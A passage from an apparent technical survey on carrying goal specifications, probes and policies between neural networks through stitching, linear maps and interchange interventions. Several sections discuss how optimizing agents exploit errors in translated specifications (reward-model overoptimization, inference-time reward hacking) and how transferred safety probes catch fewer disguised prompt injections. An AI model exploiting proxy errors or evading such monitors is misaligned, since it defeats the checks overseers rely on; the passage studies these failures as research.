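In another test, neither network had seen the added pixels during its own training. Athanasiadis and colleagues switched the pixels between classes and measured how much the stitched network's agreement with the receiver fell. The agreement fell under every objective, so the stitching layer had learned to use a cue that neither network had been trained on.

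### Inputs the source cannot tell apart

Their proposed solution, invariance-aware stitching, changes the training images instead of the objective. For each image x, they adjust random noise for 200 steps until the source represents the result, x′, almost exactly as it represents x. They train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response to x′, then test it on ordinary images.

If the source responds only to the added pixels, x′ could be noise with the right pixels but no cat. The stitch then learns to translate the source's representation of a cat photograph into the receiver's response to noise, so it fails on real cat photographs. With this training, agreement between the pixel-trained source and the ordinary receiver fell to chance, and the use of unfamiliar pixels dropped sharply. The new images did not help when training on class labels, because that objective does not use the receiver's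 response to x′.

The method searches for inputs that the source represents alike but the receiver represents differently. No map from the source's representations to the receiver's can separate these inputs. However, the search starts from noise and may produce images that never occur in practice, so two networks could fail the test and still agree on every situation the specification has to cover.

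Athanasiadis and colleagues also note that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to judge the method against, and they tested only image classifiers. When one large vision transformer was stitched to itself, the version of the method that matches the receiver's output probabilities failed to find the identity map, so low agreement under this method does not always reflect a real difference.

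### What a small stitching penalty measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make precise what task loss matching can establish. Let Z₁ be the source's representation, Z₂ the receiver's and Y the label. They prove that

usable information about Y in Z₂ beyond Z₁ = max(0, best stitched loss − receiver's loss)

The loss here is cross-entropy. "Usable" means available to the receiver's remaining layers, either directly or through one of the permitted stitching layers. A penalty of zero therefore means that the source has all the information the receiver could use to predict the label Y. It implies nothing about other content. Showing that two networks hold the same information about Y requires a good stitch in each direction.

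This explains the result of the colour experiment. When colour always matches the digit, the two cues carry exactly the same information about the label, so the measure correctly shows no difference. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the networks would also agree on other images.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser task derived from it. If two networks hold the same information about dog breeds, they also hold the same information about whether a dog is a terrier. The reverse does not follow, and similarity on breeds does not imply similarity on whether the dog is injured. A researcher who wants to transfer a specification should therefore choose a task that makes at least every distinction the specification makes.

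The most direct choice is to make the specification itself the task, training S so that U(S(s(x))) equals U(r(x)). If U is a linear probe, the stitching layer then adds nothing, because this is the same as training a new probe on the source to imitate the old one. Applying a probe with weights w after S is the same as applying a probe with weights Sᵀw to the source, and these can be any weights when S is unrestricted and w is not zero. The new probe could still learn to detect bandages instead of wounds.

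## What a low average loss can leave out

Researchers rarely train a map on the specification it will transfer. They usually fit it for general use and report an average, such as the share of variance it explains or the loss of the stitched network. A specification can fail even when these averages are good.

### Goal-relevant distinctions

For a situation x, let h(x) be the old network's representation and h′(x) the new one's. Two situations x and y form a goal-relevant distinction if U(h(x)) and U(h(y)) differ. Call the difference Δ, and let ε be the error that translation adds to a value:

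Δ = U(h(x)) − U(h(y))
ε(x) = U(T(h′(x))) − U(h(x))

After translation, the difference becomes Δ + ε(x) − ε(y). The map keeps the two situations in the right order if this has the same sign as Δ, and loses the distinction between them if it is zero. The sign is certain to stay the same when both errors are smaller than |Δ|/2 in magnitude. For example, if U gives a healthy animal 1 and an injured one 0, errors smaller than 0.5 can't change their order.

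The usual training objectives average ‖T(h′) − h‖² or a task loss over many inputs, and neither includes U. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity even though each preserves a readout that the other damages. Suppose one reconstruction maps the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25, but a specification that reads the first coordinate is exact only under the second.

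### Features with little variance

Suppose the old representation consists of two independent features, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1. A map that reproduces the first feature and replaces the second with its average explains 99 per cent of the variance. But a specification that depends only on the second feature, applied to the map's output, gives every state the same value.

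A network may rely heavily on a feature that has little variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to compute two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and the gap narrowed when the hard feature came first in training. Networks can also represent a hard feature in several ways that no linear map connects. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original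 experiments, warns that squared-error objectives favour high-variance features and may neglect others that the network uses.

Large language models can be far more lopsided. In their middle layers, a few "massive activations" put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction, according to Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. If that direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the reconstruction gets it almost exactly right, then

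unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w₁)

Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The unexplained fraction was therefore about 890 times larger outside that direction than overall. The same arithmetic applies to a map between networks. A simple precaution is to remove the dominant direction before scoring. Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes has the same effect. This lowered the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7 per cent.

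Probes that depend on low-variance directions seem to transfer less well. Alpman and Altun compared probes that amplify such directions with simple probes that use only the average difference between two groups. The simple probes transferred best on all four main tasks. For truthfulness, the last step towards the simple probe lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.87 in the original model but raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 after transfer. Low variance doesn't fully explain poor transfer, however. Alpman and Altun expected probes with much of their weight outside the anchors' main directions to transfer badly, but they found no such relation.

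### Rare situations

Suppose a stitched language model does as well as the receiver except on one input in 10,000, where its loss is 5 nats higher. An extra 5 nats means that the correct token has become about 150 times less likely. The effect on the average loss is

5 × 1/10,000 = 0.0005 nats

Chen and colleagues measured loss penalties of about 0.3 nats when stitching between two sizes of GPT-2, in both directions. A rare failure that adds 0.0005 nats to the average loss is about 600 times smaller, so nobody would notice it in such a figure. Training would also do little to correct it, because an improvement of 0.0005 nats on ordinary text lowers the average just as much.

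A random test set may also miss the problem. If one input in 10,000 is of the rare kind, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. To be 95 per cent confident that a map fails on fewer than one input in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random inputs without a failure.

Rare cases matter for goals because many goals concern emergencies, or situations where two things that usually occur together don't. Most animals that look uninjured are uninjured, so a map can confuse the two properties while barely raising its average loss. Rarity may also explain why Chen and colleagues' steering vectors for less common languages transferred poorly. For example, the smaller Gemma model produced Latvian in half of its answers when steered with its own Latvian vector, but in none when steered with the vector transferred from the larger model.

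### Distinctions that only one network represents

A linear map from a wider network to a narrower one must discard something. Its matrix A has a null space, the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. Adding such a vector to a state leaves the translation, and therefore the value, unchanged:

U(T(h′ + v)) = U(T(h′))

If the map A keeps only the first two of three coordinates, it sends both (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) to (1, 0). A linear map from the larger Gemma 2 model to the smaller, with widths of 3,584 and 2,304, has a null space of at least 1,280 dimensions, and differences between states that lie within that space don't affect the map's output.

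Suppose the old network represents only whether an animal is injured, while the new one also represents whether an injured animal is in pain or under anaesthetic. The old specification U gives both cases the same value, so by the definition above, the map T has made no mistake. But the people who wrote U might have cared about the difference if the old network had been able to express it. An agent guided by U∘T would accept any amount of pain in exchange for a tiny gain in something that U does measure.

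When the new network is narrower than the old one, the map can lose distinctions that U made. The translated states then fill only part of the old space, and a probe perpendicular to that part gives them all the same score.

A large null space isn't necessarily harmful. Alpman and Altun fitted their rotations on 600 anchor sentences, so each map could carry at most 599 of the 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions in their models. Many probes still transferred well, presumably because the maps preserved the directions they used.

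### Searching for high scores

When an agent uses a specification to choose among states, its choices favour states whose values the map overestimates, whereas a monitor only applies the specification to whatever states come up.

Suppose two states both have a true value of 0, and each translated score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each score is correct on average. The agent picks the state with the higher score, which is −1 only if both errors are negative, a chance of one in four. The average score of its choice is therefore

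¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5

though the true value is still 0. With N states, the average overestimate is 1 − 2/2ᴺ, which is 0.998 for ten.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it does not depend on the particular errors. Let S be a state's score and V its true value. If state i has the highest score and state j is truly the best, then Sᵢ ≥ Sⱼ and Vⱼ ≥ Vᵢ, so

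Sᵢ − Vᵢ ≥ Sⱼ − Vⱼ

If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the chosen state's overestimate averages at least zero. When the states are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate is 0.56 with two states, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

The curse weakens when the states really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three states whose true values are evenly spaced. With a gap of 1 between neighbours, the overestimate is 0.54, and the agent picks the best state 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. (The original paper had given the overestimate for a gap of 1 as only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

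An overestimate is not always a reason to stop searching. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when true values and errors are independent and normal, a fixed share of any gain in the score is real:

real share = Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the true values have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.25, the share is 80 per cent, and states with higher scores are still better on average.

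The outcome is worse when most errors are tiny but a few are huge. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the map is exact except on one state in 10,000, which is worthless but receives a score of 5. Whenever the agent's search includes such a state, the agent chooses it.

| States searched | Chance of including a mistranslated state | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
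| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.00 |

The average error over all states is only about 0.0005, and a search of 100 states gives excellent results, but a search of 10,000 states gives very poor ones.

Other work also suggests that extreme errors matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the gap between a measure and a goal follows a power law, maximising the measure can eventually make the two negatively correlated. In simulations with up to 65,536 options, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found that true value kept rising with more options when the errors were normal. When the errors came from the Lévy distribution, whose extremes are so large that its variance is infinite, the chosen option was never significantly better than average.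 *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect ones, and shows that even with normal distributions, searching through more answers can hurt if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgments. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a prompt and kept the one that the imitation scored highest. The true score at first rose with the number of answers and later fell. For n answers, it followed the curve

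true score = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

where α and β depend on the imitation. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger imitations and more training data gave better true scores. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, as Gao and colleagues point out, so the imitations must have made errors of some other kind. No map between networks was involved, but a translated specification is likewise an imperfect copy of the original, and an agent could exploit its errors in the same way.

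The best amount of search is hard to know in advance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four patterns as search gets stronger: true value may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes selection on noise from cases where a strong search reaches states unlike any on which the measure was known to work. The second problem is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as the system scales up.

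### Error bounds and unfamiliar inputs

For a linear specification U(h) = w·h + c, the average translation error does limit the average error in value. If e = T(h′) − h, then

average of ε² = average of (w·e)² ≤ ‖w‖² × average of ‖e‖²

The share of inputs on which |ε| exceeds a threshold t is therefore at most ‖w‖² × (average of ‖e‖²) / t². If w has length 1, the mean squared error is 0.01, and |ε| must exceed 0.5 to change a decision, then the map can cause a wrong decision on at most 4 per cent of inputs. The bound holds whichever inputs those are, so they could include every emergency.

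The averages are also taken over one particular mixture of inputs. If the mixture changes but no kind of input becomes more than K times as common, the bound grows by at most a factor of K. There is no bound for inputs that never occurred in the original mixture.

To see why, suppose the second coordinate of the new network was 0 for every input used in the fit, and the old feature equalled the first coordinate. These three maps then fit the data perfectly:

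h′₁,  h′₁ + 10h′₂,  h′₁ − 10h′₂

For a new state (1, 1), they return 1, 11 and −9. Ridge regression would choose the first because it has the smallest weights, but nothing in the data shows that it is right. An agent can cause this problem itself, because its actions help determine which states arise.

Simplified copies of a single model have a similar weakness. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) restricted parts of a model's attention computation to their main directions. The simplified copies matched the original's behavior closely on familiar inputs but less closely on unfamiliar ones, such as programming languages not seen in training.

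### Linear bridges between language models

In November 2026 experiments by Kielian and colleagues, a linear map carried speech from one language model into another only if it had been fitted on speech, which shows how abrupt this limit can be. The table covers six maps from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-3-4B. The two adapters feed the output of the speech models Whisper and Moonshine into Gemma-2. PIQA tests physical common sense; guessing scores 50 per cent, and the unmodified model scores about 79. Word error rates can exceed 100 per cent because a model may add words that nobody spoke.

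| Map fitted on | PIQA with mapped vocabulary | Loss when copying text (nats) | Word errors, Whisper speech | Word errors, Moonshine speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 77.2% | | 264% | 331% |
| Speech transcripts | 54.2% | 0.004 | 375% | 395% |
| Whisper speech | 52.5% | 7.44 | 3.2% | 75% |
| Moonshine speech | 51.9% | 6.92 | 67% | 4.3% |
| Whisper speech and Wikipedia text | 57.6% | 0.010 | 3.3% | 154% |
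| Speech from both adapters | 52.0% | 6.91 | 3.1% | 4.3% |

One linear map could handle both text and Whisper speech, but no single map in the table did well at everything.

Kielian and colleagues also found that, in Gemma-2's input space, none of the 163,983 shared tokens had a speech vector among its ten nearest neighbours. The 64 directions along which token vectors are largest accounted for 28 per cent of the tokens' total squared length, but only 5 to 7 per cent of the speech vectors'. Fitting a map on tokens therefore gave little assurance that it would be accurate in the directions that account for most of the speech vectors' squared length. Kielian and colleagues caution that the geometry alone does not prove why the maps fail.

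Some failed translations looked normal. One version of the vocabulary map placed speech vectors about as close to Gemma-3's token vectors as ordinary tokens are to one another, but the speech vectors that Gemma-3 can transcribe lie far from its tokens.

A map can also work well on a typical input but fail badly on others. Kielian and colleagues trained a second Whisper adapter that differed from the first only in the optimizer, then passed its output through the map fitted on the first. The median recording had a word error rate of 5 per cent, but the rate over all recordings was 40 per cent. About half of those errors came from 286 of the 2,620 recordings, mostly long ones, for which the model produced no text.

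These results come from maps between the input layers of language models with at most 4 billion parameters, with one training run per configuration. The successful speech maps also needed recordings paired with transcripts, just as a new adapter would, so their success doesn't by itself show that the two models' input spaces are related.

### When a map may be good enough

These failures are not inevitable. People constantly write and talk about the distinctions they care about, so those distinctions may be prominent in the data. Alpman and Altun fitted maps on only 600 neutral sentences and used them to transfer probes for harmful content and for the difficulty of mathematics problems. The transferred probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the receiving model. One test included safe prompts with alarming words, so recognising such words was not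 enough to do well. Sadeghi and Becker point out that maps fitted without examples of a concept can transfer it only if both models encode it along directions that the map matches. The successful transfers suggest that models often do this for common concepts.

When the new network is a descendant of the old one, a probe may transfer without a map. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on the original set of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on another. Duan found large drops after about half of the fine-tuning updates, so this stability may depend on the models or the concept.

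Researchers can also fit the map on examples chosen to suit the goal. If the rare inputs from the earlier example made up a tenth of the fitting data instead of one part in 10,000, the same 5-nat error would add 0.5 nats to the average, so removing it would substantially lower the training loss. Alpman and Altun found that anchors from four different domains raised the AUC for detecting prompt injections in an unfamiliar dataset by 0.10. Unlabelled anchors from the tasks themselves added only 0.02 on the main tasks, where transfer was already good.

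The harm from selection can also be limited. Errors that raise every state's score equally don't affect the choice. If the size of the other errors is known, an agent can discount high scores accordingly, which removes the optimizer's curse in Smith and Winkler's model. Ben-Haim objects that the necessary probabilities are often unavailable.

Anyone who wants to justify relying on a map T needs evidence that it works for the specification U that it will carry. They should measure the error on pairs of situations that U distinguishes, and deliberately sample the rare ones. If the map had no failures in a test on 300 emergencies, they could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 per cent of similar emergencies. If an agent will optimise the specification, they also need to search for states that U∘T scores highly and have those states evaluated by people, or by the old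 network where it is reliable.

The sceptics' constructed examples show that a feature with 1 per cent of the variance could disappear, but not that the features behind real goals do. Stronger evidence would be a specification that passed tests on goal-relevant examples and then failed in use, or one that broke down under search sooner than a specification built directly for the new network. Alpman and Altun have a small result of the second kind. They let an attacker make 20 attempts to disguise each prompt injection, and set the probes to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless prompts. A probe trained on the receiving model still caught 83 per cent of the attacks, while a transferred probe caught 50 per cent. Combining transferred probes from four layers raised the transferred figure to 64 per cent.

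## Testing a map by intervening on representations

Two networks can represent the same variable but use it differently. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) mention a language model in which a linear probe can read the moral framing of a text, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. A second model might represent the framing in the same way and base its verdicts on it. Correlating the two models' representations would not reveal this difference. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing networks with brains. Measures such as CKA show what a population of neurons does collectively, but not how it is organised to do it.

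Stitching runs the receiver but replaces the whole representation at once. Smith and colleagues showed with colour patches that a stitched network can succeed as long as each class is mapped to some region that the receiver labels correctly. To test whether a particular variable plays the same role in both networks, a researcher has to change only that variable.

### Swapping one variable

An interchange intervention does this with two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the part of the source's representation that encodes one variable into the base's representation, and lets the network finish running. If the network uses that part as expected, it should respond as if the base input had the source's value for that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new trials in which the output matches this prediction. *Everything, Everywhere,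 All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that interventions have the same effects in the network as in the procedure it is supposed to follow.

A network rarely stores a variable in a single coordinate. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, therefore learns a rotation that gathers the variable into a few coordinates. The researcher swaps those coordinates and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the predictions, while the network stays frozen.

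### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to swaps between networks. For two networks, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Give each network its own rotation, Q_A and Q_B, which may also change the overall scale.
2. Choose how many of the rotated coordinates the networks will share.
3. Run A on a source input and B on a base input, rotate both representations, replace B's shared coordinates with A's, and rotate the result back.
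4. Let B continue from the new representation, and compare its output with the predicted output.
5. Do the same from B to A, and also between two inputs within A and within B. Adjust both rotations to reduce the average of the four losses.
6. Test the rotations on new pairs of inputs, and report the accuracy of the worst direction.

If the networks have the same width, the third step computes

h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + DQ_A h_A]

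where D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the shared coordinates and zeros for the rest.

For example, suppose networks A and B each use two coordinates to represent a count of objects and the type of the last object. A stores the two values in that order, and B stores the same pair rotated counterclockwise by a quarter turn, so B represents a count of 3 and type 2 as (−2, 3). A's representation is (5, 1). Undoing B's rotation gives (3, 2), replacing the count with A's gives (5, 2), and reapplying the rotation gives (−2, 5). B now has A's count but keeps its own object type. A stitch would have given B both of A's values, represented in B as (−1, 5), so its success would not show which value mattered.

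Swaps within a network make the shared coordinates less likely to include anything irrelevant to behaviour. When the researcher wants to transfer a single variable, the predicted output is what the base network should produce given the source's value of that variable. To transfer everything that affects behaviour, Grant instead trains the base network to continue as the source would have.

### Results on counting networks

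Most of Grant's experiments used small networks that count. In the main task, a network sees between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. If it has seen three objects and receives a count of five from another network, it should produce five responses. All the networks performed their tasks almost perfectly before the comparison.

Four shared coordinates were enough to transfer the behaviour between recurrent networks with 128 coordinates, and two were enough for a stitching layer. According to Grant, stitching is less demanding because the layer can use directions that the source does not, and because it needs to produce only one adequate vector for each behaviour, whereas a swapped value has to work alongside whatever else the base representation contains.

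Similarity indices also gave different results from swaps. One index, representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlates the two networks' tables of distances between inputs. RSA scores were low for the input embeddings of two recurrent networks that differed only in random seed, although swaps between those embeddings worked well. Rank correlation caused part of this disagreement, since ordinary correlation brought the scores close to their maximum.

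The hidden states of recurrent networks and transformers scored as fairly similar on CKA and RSA, but swapping states between them worked poorly. A recurrent network carries the count forward in its state, whereas these transformers recompute it from earlier tokens at every step. Changing one hidden state therefore does not change the transformer's later count, even though a specification could still read the count from either network.

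Grant also trained networks to respond with the count modulo 4, or with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a count variable in each kind of network, but the variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. Swapping the count of objects with the number of steps remaining in an arithmetic problem worked well, but swapping it with the running total worked less well. Limiting the total to the same range of values reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Different networks can therefore represent even a simple numerical variable in different ways.

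The only test on larger models used versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that Grant fine-tuned on toxic or nontoxic text. Representations transferred more successfully between toxic models than between toxic and nontoxic ones, but for nontoxic models, the type of partner made no significant difference. The training signal was the source model's own next tokens, so the test measured how well text generation transferred in general and did not isolate toxicity.

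### When one network cannot be changed

Sometimes researchers can record a system's representations but cannot alter them and observe the result. This is common with brains, and it would also be true of an old network if only its stored representations survived. Researchers can still swap representations from the recorded system into the working network, but Grant found that training on these swaps alone produced rotations that worked poorly in the other direction.

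The proposed remedy replaces the missing behaviour with counterfactual latent vectors. These are recorded representations that already have the values a successful swap should produce. If a swap should give a count of 5, the target is a recorded state with a count of 5. For a swapped vector h and target t, the extra loss is

½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Grant tested this loss by using one recurrent network's behaviour only for evaluation, not for training. Adding the loss gave better swaps into that network than stitching trained on behaviour or stitching trained on the same latent vectors. If a system were truly inaccessible, though, nobody could check the swaps into it.

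### States the network never reaches

A swap can combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that unless the region is a box aligned with the axes, exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces a state outside it.

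Such states are harmless if the difference has no effect on later computation. But they can also activate parts of the network that normally stay silent. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a hidden unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This unit outputs zero for every natural state in either of two classes. Adding the average difference between the classes changes one state from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's output to 0.5. The network then switches to the intended class, but only because of a unit that it never uses to recognise that class.

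*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion. In its toy network, an input x produces the state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so only the third coordinate carries x to the output. Suppose we replace the state's component along (1, 1, 0) with the one from a source input whose x is larger by 1. The state changes by (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output rises by 1, exactly as if the third coordinate had increased by 1. This happens because the swap uses variation in the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which does affect the output but is always 0 when the network runs normally.

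To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues trained rotations on counterfactual latent vectors in an artificial task. The distance between the distributions of swapped and natural states fell to 0.007, from 0.032 with training on behaviour, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The rotations also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Staying close to natural states makes a hidden pathway less likely but does not rule one out. A swap can also look harmless in every context tested and still change the behaviour in another.

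Training on behaviour also biases learned directions towards large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared directions learned by DAS with whole-state patching, which copies everything at a location from one run into another and requires no training. In one movie review, copying the whole state at a verb had 9 per cent of the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer that replacing the entire input had, while copying only the learned direction had 86 per cent. Across six small models, learned directions had significantly larger effects than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

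Part of a state can have a larger effect on the output than the whole state if the other parts have the opposite effect. When the changes are small, the effects of perpendicular parts add up, so a part that contributes +3 and a remainder that contributes −2 give a whole-state effect of +1. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss favours such a part because a larger effect keeps lowering the loss. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Testing on new pairs of inputs did not remove the excess, because the bias is the same for every pair. They did not test swaps between networks, but Model Alignment Search also trains on behaviour and could have the same bias.

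### The non-linear representation dilemma

Rotations are a restrictive choice, and some variables may not lie along straight directions. But allowing more flexible maps creates a worse problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted invertible map can align a network perfectly with any algorithm for its task. An algorithm here is a proposed sequence of steps with intermediate variables, and the map must make every swap between real inputs have the predicted effect. The theorem has five conditions:

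- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
- No two inputs have the same representation at any layer.
- At every layer, some representation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets the map compute the algorithm's variables itself, as a flexible translation map can. The third ensures the map can turn the result of each swap into a representation that produces the required output.

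The experiments suggest that the problem also arises outside the theorem's conditions. In one task, a language model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something from the other. The algorithm's single variable is the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network as the map and achieved almost perfect swaps in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When they used rotations instead, accuracy became high only as the model learned the task.

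Those tests used new sentences but repeated names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, the flexible map failed on the random model. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and a rotation worked reasonably well. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A restricted map is therefore still informative if it passes a test on new entities and fails on an untrained network.

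This reply does not settle how much to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and they note that even rotations sometimes give higher accuracy than the network itself. But a rotation can also handle features that span more than one direction. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, for example, the swap can include the whole plane containing the circle.

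### Testing one goal-relevant variable

Suppose a specification depends on whether an animal is injured, and both networks recommend whether to call a vet and also name the species. A test of the shared variable could go as follows:

1. Collect photographs in which injury varies independently of species, bandages and background. Keep some species and kinds of injury for the final test.
2. Write down the prediction for each swap. Giving a healthy dog the injury value of a wounded cat should change the advice about the vet, but the network should still say "dog".
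3. Learn one rotation per network, with a small set of shared coordinates for injury. Train on swaps in all four directions, and include the species answer in the loss.
4. Repeat the procedure on untrained copies of both networks as a control.
5. Test on the reserved species and injuries, and include animals with untreated wounds and healthy animals with bandages.
6. Compare swapped states with natural states that have the same values, and check whether any normally silent units become active.

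The size of the effect also needs a reference. For swaps within a network, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the learned coordinates as a ratio to the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. If patching the whole state has no effect, a strong effect from the learned coordinates is not evidence that the network uses injury there. For swaps between networks, a reasonable reference is the effect of patching in the receiving network's own state for the same source photograph.

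The last step is to test the specification. The two rotations give a map from the new network to the old one that carries over the shared coordinates and sets the rest to their average. If a swap in the new network changes only injury, the translated specification should give the new value, and if the swap changes only the species, the specification's value should stay the same.

If swaps work within each network but not between them, both networks probably use injury but represent it in forms that these rotations cannot match. If swaps fail within the new network even after training from several starting points, that layer may have no separate injury variable, though a probe might still read injury from it.

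## Carrying rewards and policies between agents

Injury is only one part of a goal, and a few experiments have transferred more than that between networks, either the part of an agent that chooses its actions or the part of a model that assigns rewards. Most of them transfer a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions and not quite a goal. A policy reflects what worked in the situations where the agent trained, so an agent using a transferred policy may miss a better way to reach the same goal in a new situation.

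### Encoders and controllers

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If it sees its surroundings as images, one can treat its network as two parts. An encoder φ turns an image o into a representation, and a controller ψ turns the representation into an action:

action = ψ(φ(o))

Training adjusts an agent's encoder and controller together, so the controller normally works only with that encoder's coordinates. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to combine parts from different agents. An encoder trained on red grass and a controller trained to drive slowly would then make an agent that drives slowly on red grass, even though no agent had trained on that combination. With four visual styles and four tasks, a researcher could train four agents in about 13 hours instead of sixteen agents in 52 hours.

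Their main test was CarRacing, a game in which the agent steers a car seen from above. The agent earns rewards for progress and loses points for leaving the track. The visual versions had green, red or blue grass, or a more distant camera. Three other versions changed the task. One shuffled the controls, another removed the option of doing nothing, and the third took away 100 points when the car exceeded a speed limit.

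R3L trains every controller on relative representations, which are similarities to shared anchors. Games don't come with paired images, so Ricciardi and colleagues created them by replaying the same actions in two versions of the game from the same random seed, or by recolouring the frames. The anchors' representations change as the encoder trains, so R3L averages them over time to keep the controller's input steadier.

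The same group's second method, SAPS, works with existing controllers. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses the anchors to fit an affine map τ from the representations of one ordinary agent's encoder to those of another's. The combined agent computes ψ(τ(φ(o))). The fit is a form of direct matching and uses no rewards or actions.

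### Scores on the driving task

The table gives average scores. Except in the last row, the stitched scores are averages over encoders trained on green, red and blue grass. "Whole" agents kept their own encoders.

| Task | Ordinary agent, whole | Stitched without a map | R3L agent, whole | R3L, stitched | SAPS, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 845 | 93 | 813 | 792 | 819 |
| No idling | 889 | 203 | 862 | 823 | 814 |
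| Shuffled controls | 879 | 127 | 874 | 792 | 839 |
| Speed limit | 996 | 109 | 624 | 436 | 778 |
| Standard, distant camera | 872 | 73 | 820 | 575 | 718 |

On the first three tasks, SAPS kept 92 to 97 per cent of the ordinary agents' scores. Ricciardi and colleagues somewhat overstate its results in the last two rows when they describe SAPS as comparable to whole agents throughout. With the speed limit, the score fell by more than a fifth, and the standard deviations for the individual combinations ranged from 192 to 319, so some stitched agents must have done much worse than the average. R3L did even worse on this task, though its whole agents also scored poorly.

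Of everything tested in these experiments, the speed limit comes closest to a specification with a fixed threshold. An agent that slightly misjudges its speed loses little on the standard task, but near the limit it can lose 100 points for the same mistake. This may explain some of the loss, although Ricciardi and colleagues did not test it.

### Why landing is harder than driving

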